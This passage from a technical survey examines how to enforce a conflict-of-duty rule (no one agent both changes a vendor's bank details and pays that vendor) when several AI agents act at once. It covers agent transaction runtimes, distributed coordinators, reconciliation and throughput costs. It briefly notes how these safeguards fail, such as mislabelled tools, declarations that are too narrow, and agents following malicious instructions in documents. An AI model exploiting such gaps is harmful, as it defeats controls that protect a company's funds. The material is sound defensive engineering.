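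Mohammadi and colleagues ran 500 trials in which a workflow failed or lost its justification, so its email should not have gone out. A saga let 400 of the emails through, and a system that restores a checkpoint and replays the work let 200 through. Atomix, which holds emails back until commit, let none through, and neither did try-confirm-cancel, a scheme that resembles a reservation. All the systems delivered another 500 emails that should have gone out. When the researchers deliberately mislabelled the email tool as reversible, Atomix let 300 emails through, so its protection depends on people labelling the tools correctly.

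### What agent transaction runtimes protect

Atomix and Cordon are among the research systems from 2026 that add transactions to agents' tool calls. To prevent the race in run 8, such a system has to protect the history that the rule reads as well as the records that the tools use.

**Atomix**, from February 2026, wraps each tool in an adapter that names the resources a call reads or affects and says whether the effect is reversible. Reversible effects happen immediately, while irreversible ones, such as emails and transfers, wait. When the agent finishes a unit of work, its coordinating software seals the transaction so that nobody can add more reads or effects. Atomix then waits until all earlier transactions on the same resources have finished. It commits the transaction only if every resource still has the version number it had when the transaction first read it.

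In one test, four agents worked on the same retail orders, with some cancelling an order while others changed its delivery address. Over 100 runs, uncoordinated agents caused an average of 4.97 violations per run. Locking each call separately only reduced this to 4.91, because agents released the lock between reading and writing. Locking the whole workflow prevented all violations but made agents wait 112 ms on average. Atomix had no violations and no measurable waiting. It needed both the recording of reads and the version check, as violations rose to 4.83 per run without the first and 4.87 without the second.

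These are the reads that the adapters declare, normally the tools' reads. If the payment adapter declares reads of the payment record and V17's vendor record, Atomix ensures that the payment uses the current account number. It then sends the money to that account, because it doesn't check the conflict-of-duty rule. Such rules need a pre-commit hook, a function that the deployer supplies. In a test, Atomix committed all 22 invalid actions without the hook and none with it.

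For run 8, the deployer would have to do three things:

- put the rule into the hook
- have both adapters declare the purchasing agent's history for V17 as something they read and change
- mark both tools as irreversible, so that neither acts before the commit

The later call would then wait for the earlier one, find a new version number, abort and start again. On the retry, the hook would reject it. If the declared resources left out the shared history, the omission would probably go unnoticed until two calls collided. When Mohammadi and colleagues made the declared resources too narrow, 66 violations occurred in 200 trials.

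**Cordon**, from June 2026, treats a whole task as one transaction. It puts file changes in a temporary copy called shadow state, holds messages and other external actions in an outbox, and records which results the agent derived from which sources. It examines the whole task before releasing anything, so it can detect, for example, that a harmless-looking Slack message is based on a log file that contained a secret key.

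Chen and colleagues tested Cordon on 45 workflows that each contained a risky action. An unprotected agent carried out all 45 actions. Adaptations of existing defences stopped 14, noticed 5 afterwards and missed 26, while Cordon stopped all 45 before they took effect. Undoing a failed step took a median of 4.17 ms, and the agent could resume its work in all 15 trials. On ordinary τ-bench tasks, the success rate was 90.0% with Cordon and 87.5% without, a difference within measurement error. The researchers built the risky workflows themselves from categories that match Cordon's design, which makes the perfect score less impressive.

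Cordon could help with run 8 if both sub-agents belonged to the same transaction, because the change and the payment would be pending together and a suitable rule could reject the combination. If the payment came from run 9, it would be in another transaction, and Cordon would have to check a history that both runs share. Its final check compares the prepared file changes with their targets, but doesn't test whether the shared history has changed. Cordon therefore protects a task's own files and messages, but not the company-wide history that the rule reads. Chen and colleagues did not test concurrent tasks that compete under a shared rule.

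**CoAgent** fixes a serial order when the agents start and lets them write immediately. If a write affects something another agent has read, CoAgent notifies that agent, whose model decides whether to revise its work. The software itself undoes and reapplies writes that happened in the wrong order. Lyu and colleagues report that CoAgent came within 5% of the correctness of serial execution on ten workloads and ran 1.4 times as fast, while uncoordinated agents passed only 13% of trials. CoAgent protects agents' reads, but a model misjudged a notification in 5% of trials, and a payment may become irreversible before anyone can undo it. Their definition of correctness covers independent agents and explicitly excludes sub-agents of the same parent, such as 8a and 8b.

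Sun, Wang and Li (2026), in *Agentic Transaction*, apply the idea to data analysis and report a 10.6% improvement over other agents, including Claude Code, on benchmarks. Their agent explores the data, runs code and validates the result, and only validated results enter an append-only workspace. Validation is based on errors, the model's confidence and the model's review of its own work. This protects the workspace from faulty results, but quality checks can't detect when two flawless pieces of work together break a conflict-of-duty rule.

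## Decisions made on several servers

The locks, commit guards and logs described so far protect one shared history. A large company may run several decision points, either to handle more agent calls than one server can answer or to keep its agents working when a server fails. To save time, each decision point often reads its own copy of the history, called a replica. The servers send each other new entries, and a replica lags behind until they arrive.

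Suppose an entry takes 50 ms to travel. Each server locks the scope on its own replica and records an action as soon as it allows it:

| Time | Server 1 | Server 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 ms | 8a asks to change V17's bank details; the server locks the scope and finds an empty history | |
| 5 ms | Allow; the server records the change and unlocks the scope | |
| 30 ms | | 8b asks to release the payment; the server locks the scope and finds an empty history |
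| 35 ms | | Allow; the server records the payment and unlocks the scope |
| 55 ms | | The change arrives from server 1 |
| 85 ms | The payment arrives from server 2 | |

Both servers work correctly, and either one working alone would have denied the payment. The two decisions don't overlap, since server 1 finishes 25 ms before 8b's call arrives. But a lock on server 1 has no effect on server 2.

Limiting the age of replicas doesn't solve this. Both replicas in the table would satisfy a limit of 100 ms. Shajari notes that, without further synchronization or fencing, such a limit can't guarantee that decisions use the current state. Even if a server has just read the current state, that state can change before the effect commits, so the company has to prevent both faults.

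*KedgeFlow* (2026), which describes a control system for companies' AI agents, gives a similar example. A service runs on three machines and needs at least two of them. Two agents each get approval to take a different machine offline. Each approval is reasonable given the initial state, but together they leave only one machine running. The paper uses this example to motivate its design, but its prototype does not demonstrate reservations across several resources.

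### Sending each scope to one server

The simplest remedy is to have one server decide all the calls of a scope. The enforcement point turns the scope's key into a number and uses it to pick the server:

```
key = ("purchasing-agent", "V17")
server = servers[stable_hash(key) % len(servers)]
```

Both calls in run 8 then reach the same server, where an ordinary lock makes them take turns. Calls about V18 can go to another server, and the servers don't need to exchange messages before deciding. Every enforcement point must compute the same number for the same key. Python's built-in `hash` is unsuitable because by default it gives different results for the same text in different processes. A load balancer that only keeps each network session on one server isn't enough, since 8a and 8b may have separate sessions.

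Routing fails when a call falls under rules with different scopes. *Authorization middleware for Software as a Service* (Decat, 2016) gives two typical rules. A user who has seen documents of Bank A is barred from seeing those of Bank B, and users may share an article at most five times in total. The bank rule depends on the history of the subject (whoever makes the request), while the sharing limit depends on the history of the resource (the object of the request). If the company routes by user, two users' requests to share the same article can reach different servers. If it routes by article or document, one user's requests for the two banks' documents can reach different servers.

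Failover, the replacement of a failed server, is also difficult. Suppose one of ten servers crashes and the enforcement points remove it from their lists. With the formula above, about 90% of scopes move to a different server, because dividing by nine usually leaves a different remainder from dividing by ten. Better formulas move only the failed server's scopes. But the enforcement points may not all update their lists at the same time. If the old server was only slow, one enforcement point might send 8a's call to it while another sends 8b's to its replacement. As with an expired lease, the history then has to reject entries from the old server.

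The replacement also needs every entry that the old server made. One solution is for a group of servers to keep copies of the same log and treat an entry as confirmed only after a majority has stored it. Any two majorities share at least one server, so a new leader can recover every confirmed entry. *Faramesh* (2026), a design for authorizing agents' actions, allows this kind of replication and requires strongly consistent policy state within each customer organization. It requires decision logs to be in causal order, meaning that each entry comes after everything it depended on, but it does not require a single order across organizations. Within one organization, causal order alone would be too weak for run 8, because it leaves two simultaneous decisions unordered.

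### Two coordinators and two conflict checks

All decision points could also share one database and use the locks or commit guards from earlier sections. This is probably enough for many companies, but Decat argues that it isn't for large online services, because MySQL, for example, uses a single master server for all transactions that both read and write. Cassandra and MongoDB spread their data over many machines, but in 2016 Decat described their transactions as limited to a single row or document. That is enough for the conflict-of-duty rule, which needs only one row for each principal and vendor, but not for a request that updates both a user's and an article's record.

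Decat, Lagaisse and Joosen published an algorithm in 2015 that coordinates the decision points. It assumes that each request has exactly one subject and one resource, and that the software reads everything a rule needs before recording anything. Under these conditions, optimistic concurrency control works well because the software can usually detect a conflict before it has anything to undo.

The algorithm assigns each subject and each resource to one coordinator, and workers evaluate the rules. In run 8, the purchasing agent is the subject and V17 is the resource. Decat describes the full exchange in 14 steps, which come down to these:

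1. The enforcement point sends the request to the subject coordinator, which is responsible for the purchasing agent.
2. The subject coordinator gives the request an identifier, attaches recent updates to the agent's data, and forwards it to the resource coordinator, which is responsible for V17.
3. The resource coordinator attaches recent updates to V17's data and passes the request to a worker.
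4. The worker applies the rules. It sends the subject coordinator the decision, a list of the data it read, and any updates to record.
5. The subject coordinator checks whether any of the agent's data that the worker read has changed in the meantime. If not, it enters the agent's updates tentatively and asks the resource coordinator to do its own check.
6. The resource coordinator checks V17's data in the same way. If it finds no conflict, it records V17's updates and confirms.
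7. The subject coordinator makes the tentative updates final and returns the decision.

If either check fails, the coordinators clear their notes on the request and a worker evaluates it again. If the resource coordinator finds the conflict, the subject coordinator also restarts any other request whose worker used the tentative updates.

Suppose the company stores the history of changes and payments with the purchasing agent. The workers evaluate both calls in run 8 against an empty history and allow both. The result for the change reaches the subject coordinator first and passes both checks. When the result for the payment arrives, the coordinator detects that the agent's list of changes has been updated since the worker read it. The evaluation of the payment restarts with the new entry attached, and this time the worker denies the payment. As with locks, keeping a separate entry for each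 vendor avoids unnecessary conflicts.

The attached updates also deal with lagging replicas. Each coordinator keeps an update for longer than the database takes to copy it, so a worker can safely read an old replica. This works only if the lag has a reliable upper limit. If copying takes longer than expected, the coordinator may discard the update before the replica receives it, and the worker would allow the payment.

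According to Decat, the protocol has no race conditions of its own, because requests for the same subject and resource always go through the same coordinators in the same order. Messages between the coordinators must also arrive in the order they were sent.

Decat tested a prototype written in Scala, using 14 rules from a patient-monitoring service. Evaluating the rules took an average of 2.27 ms. A central coordinator on the same machine as the worker added 0.98 ms per request. With distributed coordinators, the added time grew with their number but approached a limit of about 14 ms, because a request never involves more than two coordinators. With *n* coordinators, the chance that the same one handles both the subject and the resource is 1/*n*, so nearly all requests need two when *n* is large.

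Throughput rose only 37%, from 898 requests per second with one distributed coordinator to 1,232 with two, partly because the machines use some of their capacity to send messages to each other. Throughput kept rising up to ten machines, the largest number tested. A central coordinator serving several worker machines levelled off at about 2,800 requests per second with two processors and 4,600 with four. Decat puts the distributed version in the same order of magnitude, so it was not clearly faster at this size. Its advantage is that its throughput had not yet levelled off. None of these tests included conflicts. In a separate test with artificial conflicts, throughput fell as conflicts became more common and reached zero when every attempt conflicted.

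Decat left crash recovery for future work but describes a case in which a coordinator records that a subscriber has watched a film, then crashes before returning the decision. The subscriber loses one film from the monthly allowance without seeing it. In run 8, the same crash would leave a false entry that blocks payments to V17. Storing each decision and returning it if the request is repeated would solve this.

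### FACADE

Bui and colleagues designed FACADE to answer requests with fewer messages. It also assigns subjects and resources to coordinators, but it orders requests by timestamp. The first coordinator to receive a request stamps it with the current time, and the outcome must be the same as if the requests had run one at a time in timestamp order.

To achieve this, FACADE keeps old versions of the data. Each version has a write time, which is the timestamp of the request that created it, and a read time, which is the latest timestamp of any request that has read it. A request with timestamp *t* reads the newest version written at or before *t*. If it wants to write, the coordinator looks up the same version *v* and restarts the request if

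$$\text{read time}(v) > t,$$

because a request that comes later in the order has already read the data without this write.

A read never has to restart, because the version it needs is still available. If an earlier write arrives late, the write restarts instead. A worker can therefore send the answer to a read-only request straight to the caller without a conflict check.

In run 8, suppose the change gets timestamp 100 and the payment gets 102. The lists of changes and payments are both empty:

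1. The worker for the change reads the list of payments, and the worker for the payment reads the list of changes. Both allow their calls.
2. The payment needs to add an entry to the list of payments. Only the change has read this list, at time 100, so the payment can go ahead.
3. The change needs to add an entry to the list of changes. The payment read this list at time 102, which is later than 100, so the change restarts.
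4. With a new timestamp of 110, the worker for the change finds the payment and denies the change.

If the result for the change arrives first, the coordinator makes it wait, because a request with a later timestamp might still read the list. A steady stream of reads could make a write wait for a long time, so FACADE delays new reads that might conflict with a waiting write. In the 2015 algorithm, frequent writes can instead make a read restart repeatedly.

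The timestamps come from different servers' clocks. If one clock is slow, a read-only request could get an earlier timestamp than a write that has already finished, and read the old version. The outcome would still be serializable, but it would break the real-time condition of policy-state serializability. The two calls in run 8 are safe even with a slow clock, because both write to the history and one of them would have to restart.

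FACADE as published handles only requests that update at most one object. Bui and colleagues found that every example policy in the papers they cite stays within this limit. But a purchasing department could easily need a payment to update both the agent's history and the budget of a team that is neither the subject nor the resource of the request. The 2015 algorithm doesn't cover this case either.

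Bui and colleagues compared the two algorithms by programming both in Python and running them on three desktop PCs. They emulated ten coordinators by giving the subject and the resource the same coordinator in 10% of requests. They also set the share of requests that could update data to 10%. For the last two rows of the table, they cut the number of objects from 1,000 to 200 to cause more conflicts.

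| Measurement | FACADE | Decat and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Average latency with one client | 37.7 ms | 91.1 ms |
| Network messages per request | 3.8 | 5.6 |
| Peak throughput, requests per second | 344 | 318 |
| Throughput with more conflicts | 295 | 305 |
| Restarts with more conflicts, out of 5,000 requests | 16 | 6 |

The message counts follow from the designs. When a request involves two coordinators, FACADE sends four messages over the network and the 2015 algorithm sends six. When it involves one, both send two. With one coordinator in 10% of cases, the averages are

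$$0.9 \times 4 + 0.1 \times 2 = 3.8 \quad\text{and}\quad 0.9 \times 6 + 0.1 \times 2 = 5.6.$$

Saving 1.8 messages on a fast local network can't account for a difference of 53 ms. FACADE also caches data that workers have already read, which saves database queries, and Bui and colleagues credit both improvements. Some of the advantage therefore comes from caching rather than timestamps, and a developer could probably add a similar cache to the older algorithm. Python slowed both programs, so the ratio between their times is more informative than the absolute times. At peak throughput FACADE was only 8% ahead, and with more conflicts it fell 3% behind.

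### Deciding first and reconciling later

Both algorithms must reach the responsible coordinators before answering. *To the Best of Knowledge and Belief* (Jacob and Hartenstein, 2025) describes the opposite approach, eventually consistent access control. Each server decides from the information it has, lets the action happen, and reconciles its records with the other servers afterwards.

The main example is Matrix, a messaging system in which independent servers keep copies of each chat group's messages and permissions. Its public network has more than 100,000 servers, and France, Sweden and Germany run private networks for their public sectors. *Towards System-Oriented Formal Verification of Local-First Access Control* (2026) also lists the German healthcare system and NATO as users. The paper proves that a simplified authorization algorithm is correct but does not attempt to verify the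 one Matrix uses.

In Matrix, every action is a signed event that contains hashes of the latest events its creator had received. These links show which events came before it, but leave simultaneous events unordered. To compute the current state, each server puts all its events into one sequence and uses a fixed priority rule for the simultaneous ones. It then authorizes each event on two grounds:

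- **The events its creator had.** The links fix what these were, so the answer never changes. A server refuses to store an event that fails this check.
- **All the events before it in the sequence.** This answer can change, because an event that arrives late may belong earlier in the sequence. A server keeps an event that fails this check but ignores it when computing the state.

Jacob and Hartenstein illustrate this with an electronic health record. A patient withdraws a doctor's permission to edit her personal data. The doctor's server is cut off from the network at the time, so it accepts the doctor's next edit. When the connection returns, the priority rule puts the withdrawal before the edit, and the doctor's server discards the edit and restores the old data.

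This approach guarantees that servers with the same events compute the same state and the same permissions. If one correct server has an event, all the other correct servers eventually receive it, provided they can eventually communicate. The approach doesn't guarantee how long this takes or that an earlier decision will stand. In return, a server can answer without waiting for the network, even when it can't reach any other server. The system also tolerates any proportion of malicious servers, whereas a coordinated system needs more than two thirds of its servers to be honest. A company that runs all its own decision points may not need that much protection.

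In run 8, server 1 could allow the change and server 2 the payment, as in the table at the start of this section. Each event passes the check against the history its creator had. If the priority rule then puts the change first, every server agrees that the payment was unauthorized and leaves it out of the computed state, but the bank has already sent the money. The records are consistent with the rule but omit a payment that happened, so the company would have to restore it and mark it as a breach.

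Jacob and Hartenstein acknowledge that, without coordination, a system can enforce only invariant-confluent rules, meaning rules that still hold after servers merge their states. The conflict-of-duty rule is not invariant-confluent.

A company could still reduce the damage by giving payments priority over changes, so that reconciliation reverses the change, which is easier to undo. It could also make sure that a new account number and its history entry always reach a server together. Any server with the new number would then also have the entry and deny the payment, so any payment that was allowed would go to the old account. This works only if the payment tool uses the account number the server had when it allowed the payment, not a newer one.

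Malicious servers are harder to deal with. A compromised server could receive the revocation and then issue a payment that refers only to older events. The other servers can't tell whether this payment was backdated or delayed. In Matrix, the priority rule can void such an event if it puts the revocation first, but this doesn't reverse a bank payment that has already been made.

In *GUARDTs*, Kuessner, Mogk and colleagues (2026) apply the same approach to individual fields of shared data. In their example, Alice revokes the access of Eve, whose tablet has been stolen. The servers keep an edit by Eve that had already reached Alice, but undo one that was simultaneous with the revocation. They don't try to undo reads, because Eve's tablet already has the data. An analyst could therefore break a Chinese Wall rule by reading two competitors' files through two servers, and reconciliation would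 come too late to prevent it.

### When later detection is enough

Once the servers have exchanged their entries, finding a breach is easy:

```
SELECT c.principal, c.vendor, c.at AS changed, p.at AS paid
FROM history c
JOIN history p ON p.principal = c.principal
              AND p.vendor = c.vendor
WHERE c.action = 'change' AND p.action = 'payment'
  AND p.at > c.at - interval '30 days'
  AND p.at < c.at + interval '30 days';
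```

The query finds both orders. It has to search the original events, because the reconciled state may leave out one of the two actions. A daily job must also include entries dated before its last run, because a server that was offline for two days may deliver them late.

Many everyday systems already accept this kind of delay. Jacob and Hartenstein mention cash machines that pay out while offline and payments on board planes, where a bank can check for overdrafts later. Electronic door locks also often rely on an old access list. An unauthorized person may get in, but a lock that refused everyone during a network failure might keep out the people who could repair the network.

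Detecting violations later is reasonable if the possible loss is small, the company can recover it, and someone will look at the results. A team that exceeds its budget by a few credits fits this description, since the company can deduct them from the next day's budget. A payment to a fraudulent account usually doesn't, because the money may be gone by the time the query runs. The prospect of an audit won't stop an agent that is following malicious instructions in a document, though it may discourage a dishonest clerk.

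A company can sometimes detect conflicts before they take effect. If it collects payments during the day and sends them to the bank at 5 p.m., its servers could reconcile their histories at 4:45 and remove any payment that conflicts with a change. Every server would have to deliver its entries and stop accepting changes for those vendors before the payments go out. The servers would still have to coordinate, but once a day instead of at every call.

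### When the servers can't reach each other

A network partition is a failure that splits the servers into groups that can't communicate. If 8a's call reaches a server in one group and 8b's call reaches a server in the other, neither server can find out what the other has allowed. If both decide from their own histories, they may allow both actions. To prevent that, at least one server has to refuse or postpone its call, even if there turns out to be no other call.

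The company can decide in advance which group of servers may continue during a partition. With majority replication, two of three servers can continue while the third denies every call the rule covers. With routing by scope, the group that contains V17's server can decide calls about V17. But a server can't reliably tell a partition from a slow connection, so the other group must not replace V17's server just because that server has stopped responding.

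For the rule in run 8, the company could also treat the two actions differently. Each server decides payments on its own, but a change of bank details needs the agreement of every server:

1. The server that receives the change asks all servers to look for payments to V17 by the same principal and, in the same atomic step, to block new ones.
2. If every server reports that it has found none, the change goes ahead and the blocks become entries in the history.
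3. If a server reports a payment or doesn't answer, the change doesn't happen and the servers remove their blocks.

A payment and a change of bank details are always checked on the server that handles the payment, so they can't both pass. Two payments don't need to be checked on the same server, because the rule allows both. During a partition, the agents can keep paying vendors that have no block or recent change, but nobody can change bank details. That may suit a company that pays its vendors every week and changes their bank details once every few years. A server that loses contact after setting a block has to keep it until it receives the outcome, and every server has to preserve its records through a crash.

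The right choice during a partition depends on the rule. For a Chinese Wall rule, the server should deny access, because nobody can undo a disclosure. For a shared budget, each server can spend a share it received before the partition. For a door lock, the company may prefer to let people in. Peng argues that if a rule requires policy-state serializability and the underlying systems can't provide it, the deployment should fail or the company should explicitly weaken the guarantee. Software that silently falls back on its local replica when a request times out weakens the guarantee without anyone's approval.

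## What coordination costs in throughput

Calls that share a scope take turns, so a scope can handle only as many decisions per second as fit one after another. If each decision holds the scope for *h* seconds, the ceiling is

$$\text{decisions per second} \le \frac{1}{h}.$$

More agents or faster networks elsewhere don't raise this ceiling. The company has to shorten the hold or divide the scope.

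| What happens while a call holds the scope | Duration | Ceiling for the scope |
|---|---|---|
| The software reads the history, decides and commits | 10 ms | 100 per second |
| A tool runs | 400 ms | 2.5 per second |
| A model works out its next step | 60 s | 1 per minute |

### What to keep outside the protected interval

Waiting becomes a problem well before a scope reaches its ceiling. If calls arrive at random at an average rate of *r* per second and each holds the scope for *h* seconds, queueing theory gives an average wait of

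$$W = \frac{r h^2}{2(1 - rh)}.$$

With a 400 ms tool call inside the lock, the average wait is 0.13 seconds at one call per second, 0.8 seconds at two, and 4.8 seconds at 2.4.

Agents that start together don't request locks at random times. If *n* of them request the same lock at once and each holds it for time *h*, the last one waits for all the others, and the average wait is (*n* − 1)*h*/2. The waits that Mohammadi and colleagues measured for a global lock fit this formula closely. They averaged 564 ms with 16 agents and 2,369 ms with 64, which gives a hold time of about 75 ms in both cases.

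Model steps are usually the longest part of an agent's work. In *Position*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that many failures of multi-agent systems are concurrency faults, and that agents are especially prone to them because a model takes seconds to minutes to respond while a tool typically takes milliseconds. Under a global lock, even a call to a small, fast model holds up other agents. When Mohammadi and colleagues put a call to GPT-4o-mini between reading and writing, the lock blocked every other agent for about 700 ms each time.

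The model should therefore plan without holding the scope. Once it has chosen a call, the software acquires the scope, reads the current history, applies the rule, and commits either the effect or a claim that reserves the action. These steps must happen while the software holds the scope. Waiting for a manager and starting sub-agents should happen outside it, and a slow tool can run outside it if the software enters a claim first. If entering the claim takes 5 ms and confirming it takes another 5 ms, the scope can handle at most 100 calls per second instead of 2.5.

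Keeping the model outside the transaction also reduces aborts. In the timed tests by Zheng and colleagues, competing programs changed records while the agent paused, but the serializable transactions started only after the pause and averaged 0.00 retries. In the scripted tests, where the change arrived during the transaction, the average was 0.82.

### MasuGate's service-time experiment

Peng measured how work inside the protected interval affects throughput. In each run, 32 clients made 512 transfers spread at random over 16 scopes, so two transfers had a 1 in 16 chance of sharing a scope. No transfer needed approval and no budget ran out. The experiment added 0 to 10 ms of work inside the interval to represent a tool that has to run there. All the arrangements coordinated correctly and completed every transfer without a violation.

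| Arrangement | Transfers per second, no added work | Transfers per second, 10 ms of added work |
|---|---|---|
| Global lock | about 102 | 52.7 |
| Hand-written transaction with scoped locks | 88.8 | about 93 |
| MasuGate with transactions | 88.9 | 86.4 |
| MasuGate with reservations | below 88.9 | about 64 |

(The approximate rates follow from ratios in the paper.)

Without added work, MasuGate's transactions reached 0.87 times the global lock's rate. With 10 ms of added work, they reached 1.64 times its rate. The order reversed because, under the global lock, the added work lengthens every transfer by nearly the full 10 ms, as the ceiling of 1/*h* predicts. The lock's rate fell from 102 to 52.7 transfers per second, which corresponds to an increase from 9.8 ms to 19.0 ms per transfer.

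With scoped locks, transfers on different budgets can do their added work at the same time, so that work raised MasuGate's average interval between completed transfers only from 11.2 to 11.6 ms. But scoped locking requires more bookkeeping, and running transfers in parallel gains little when there is no added work. On these figures, the two methods would have equal throughput at roughly 1.5 ms of protected work.

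Without added work, MasuGate was as fast as the hand-written transaction, which used the same scopes, so keeping the rules separate from the program code had practically no effect on speed there. With 10 ms of added work, MasuGate was 7% slower. But the hand-written version was slightly faster with the added work than without it, so a difference of a few percent may be noise. Reservations were slower because they require extra writes, and this workload had no long waits that would have justified them.

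MasuGate's scoped locks would have allowed far more than the 86 transfers per second it reached. If each transfer holds its scope for about 20 ms, sixteen scopes could together handle up to 800 per second. Peng attributes the low absolute rates to overhead that the arrangements share, such as Python request handling, database sessions and record writing. A production system could probably be much faster, since the guards in Zheng and colleagues' tests took less than a millisecond on the same kind of database.

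The experiment ran on a single computer, so it can show that a global lock slows down as protected work grows and that scoped locks largely avoid this, but not how either performs when the database is across a network or when some scopes are much busier than others. Peng also doesn't draw conclusions from the slowest 5% of transfers, because stalls in the test program affected a different arrangement each time. The test included at most 10 ms of protected work. With a 400 ms tool inside the lock, the formula gives about 2.4 transfers per second for a global lock and at most 39 for sixteen scopes, so the advantage of scoped locks could be far larger than a factor of 1.64.

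Many companies won't need that advantage. A purchasing department whose agents make 10,000 changes and payments in an eight-hour day averages one every 2.9 seconds. Even if each one held a global lock for 10 ms, the lock would be idle more than 99% of the time.

### How many calls share a scope

How long calls wait depends less on the company's total load than on how many of them need the same scope. Consider two workloads of 50 calls per second:

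| Workload | Scopes | Calls per scope | Scope in use, 10 ms per call | Scope in use, 400 ms per call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One purchasing agent, 1,000 vendors | 1,000 | 1 every 20 s | 0.05% of the time | 2% of the time |
| 50 agents, one team budget | 1 | 50 per second | 50% of the time | 20 times the ceiling |

In the first workload, a call waits an average of 4 ms even if every tool runs inside the lock. In the second, the average wait is 5 ms when each call holds the budget for 10 ms. If each call holds it for 400 ms, calls arrive at 50 per second but finish at only 2.5 per second, so 2,850 are waiting after a minute.

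With the principal alone as the key, the first workload would also put all 50 calls per second on one scope.

Calls are rarely spread evenly. If the busiest scope receives a share *p* of all calls, the whole system's throughput can't exceed

$$\frac{1}{p\,h}.$$

With a hold of 10 ms and 1,000 equally busy vendors, this limit is 100,000 calls per second, far more than the database could handle. If half of all calls concern V17, the limit is 200 calls per second, however many other vendors there are.

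Acquiring locks in a fixed order can also reduce throughput when some scopes are busy. *Brook-2PL* (2025), which proposes a locking method for databases, tested sorted locks on a simulated store with a few popular records. Throughput fell sharply once more than 30% of the records in each transaction came from the popular ones. Sorting can put the popular locks first, so each transaction holds them while it waits for the rest. Any fixed order prevents deadlock, so the company can put the busiest locks last. For example, a batch payment would lock its forty vendors first and the team budget last.

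When many transactions need the same data, running them one at a time can be faster than letting them compete for locks. *TXSQL* (2025) describes workloads at Tencent where this may perform better because it removes the overhead of contention. An agent platform could do the same by putting all requests for a heavily used budget into one queue. The queue would keep *h* from growing as more agents arrive, though throughput would still be limited to 1/*h*.

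### Waiting, repeated work and refused calls

Locks, commit guards and reservations have different costs when calls overlap:

| Mechanism | Main cost of an overlap | Cost without an overlap | Works best when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lock | The later call waits | Acquiring and releasing the lock | The protected work is short |
| Commit guard | The later call repeats some work | Testing a condition | Overlaps are rare and repeating is cheap |
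| Reservation | The software may refuse a call that would have turned out fine | Extra writes and a clean-up job | The tool or an approval is slow |

All three mechanisms allow one of the two calls in run 8 and deny the other, and the model has to find another way to do the denied task. The choice of mechanism matters more for overlaps that break no rule, such as two payments to V17. A lock makes the second payment wait, a version guard makes the software decide again, and a well-designed reservation system lets both go ahead.

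Results from ordinary databases don't settle which mechanism is fastest. *High-Performance Concurrency Control Mechanisms for Main-Memory Databases* (2012) tested transactions that each read ten rows and wrote two in a table of only 1,000 rows. All the methods completed more than a million transactions per second, and an optimistic method was slightly faster than locking. That test used the weak Read Committed isolation level, which would not prevent the race in run 8. In *Comprehensive Framework of RDMA-enabled Concurrency Control Protocols* (2020), a comparison on networked servers, every method slowed as contention rose, and optimistic control slowed most because of its frequent, time-consuming aborts.

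An abort is much more expensive for an agent if the model has to plan again. Lyu and colleagues measured this when they compared CoAgent with older methods, treating each agent's whole task as one transaction. They tested ten pairs of tasks, which they had designed to conflict:

- **Locks** made the pairs only 1.04 times as fast as running the two agents one after the other. Agents read widely at the start and kept their locks until the end, which caused an average of 0.81 deadlocks per trial.
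- **Optimistic control** was slower than running the agents one after the other, at 0.93 times the speed. It averaged 0.95 aborts per trial and used 1.83 times as many tokens, the units of text that models process and providers bill for.

In one pair, an agent repaired three services on a cluster of servers while another set up a copy of one of them. The agents took 50.2 seconds when run in turn, 53.1 with locks, and 63.7 with optimistic control. The second agent began by listing everything on the cluster, so all three repairs conflicted with its reads. Optimistic control discarded about 32 seconds of the second agent's work, although only the choice of software image for the copy was out of date.

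Khan (2026), in *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies*, found a more moderate cost. In 155 paired sessions with GPT-4o-mini, the extra tokens used by serializable transactions closely followed

$$\text{extra tokens} \approx 108\% \times \text{abort rate}.$$

Each abort therefore made an agent repeat about one model output. At an abort rate of 10%, agents would use about 11% more tokens. The two results differ largely because an abort discarded a single output in Khan's study and an agent's entire task in Lyu and colleagues' study. Repeating only the decision, without running the model again, uses no tokens.

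Locking can also use more tokens if the model has to handle the waiting. Khan tested a workflow in which three agents in turn reported, prioritized and resolved a support ticket. Locking raised its cost by about 62% with GPT-4o and 124% with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Khan attributes to agents waiting and retrying. In the sessions with GPT-4o-mini, locking barely changed the number of tokens but made agents wait. The software should therefore wait until the lock is free instead of returning "busy" to the model, unless the wait is long enough for the model to do something else.

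Refusing an action can take less time than letting the task continue. When Chen and colleagues had Cordon reject risky actions, the average task time fell from 25.55 to 23.64 seconds because the agents stopped before the later steps. Some of this time was saved by leaving work undone. If a reservation blocks a valid payment, the company still has to make the payment later, and the model may spend longer looking for an alternative than it would have spent on a short wait.

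### Coordinating only the actions that rules name

Most of an agent's calls don't need any of these mechanisms. Suppose the purchasing agent makes 200 calls in a run, of which 190 search catalogues, read invoices or draft messages and ten are changes and payments. If the conflict-of-duty rule is the only rule that depends on history, only those ten have to go through the shared history. The other 190 can run in parallel after an ordinary permission check.

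Khan's results suggest that in many agent systems, one agent rarely acts on a value that another has since changed. He examined sixteen common ways of connecting agents and found that ten rule out such conflicts by their structure, for example by giving each agent its own data. A search of 600 recorded runs found none. However, these results concern agents' shared working data, and a search for outdated values would miss run 8, where only the company's rule connects the two calls.

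The company has to keep its list of actions complete. If a tool called `import_vendor_file` can also change bank details, it belongs on the list, even if its name doesn't suggest this. If the company records only the actions that current rules name, a new 30-day rule about vendor approvals starts without any history and can't be fully enforced for a month. Recording all changes from the start avoids this, and the records for actions that no rule uses yet don't need coordination.

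### Assigning duties before agents start

An orchestrator can settle some conflicts before any sub-agent makes a call by giving each sub-agent credentials, such as access tokens that the tools check, for only one of the two duties. Since 8a and 8b share an accountable principal, they must both receive the same duty for V17, and a different principal must handle the other duty.

The assignment still needs coordination. The software has to check the history and record the chosen duty in one atomic step, and run 9 has to follow the same assignment. But if a run makes 400 payments to 40 vendors, it needs 40 coordinated assignments instead of 400 coordinated decisions. Each assignment must stay in force until the credentials have expired and 30 days have passed since the last payment.

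Dividing the work by what agents write would miss the conflict. In Lyu and colleagues' example, one agent on the cluster only repaired existing services and the other only created a new one, but that copy still ended up with the faulty software when the agents ran without coordination. The company therefore has to divide the duties that the rule connects.

Under this method, the agent can no longer change its plan. If the purchasing agent has payment credentials for V17 and finds a new account number on an invoice, it has to pass the update to another principal, even if it hasn't paid V17 yet. Lyu and colleagues note that agents often can't know in advance what they will need to write, because their plans develop as they work. Assigning duties therefore suits routine jobs, such as a weekly payment run, better than open-ended requests.

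### Running conflicting tools one after another

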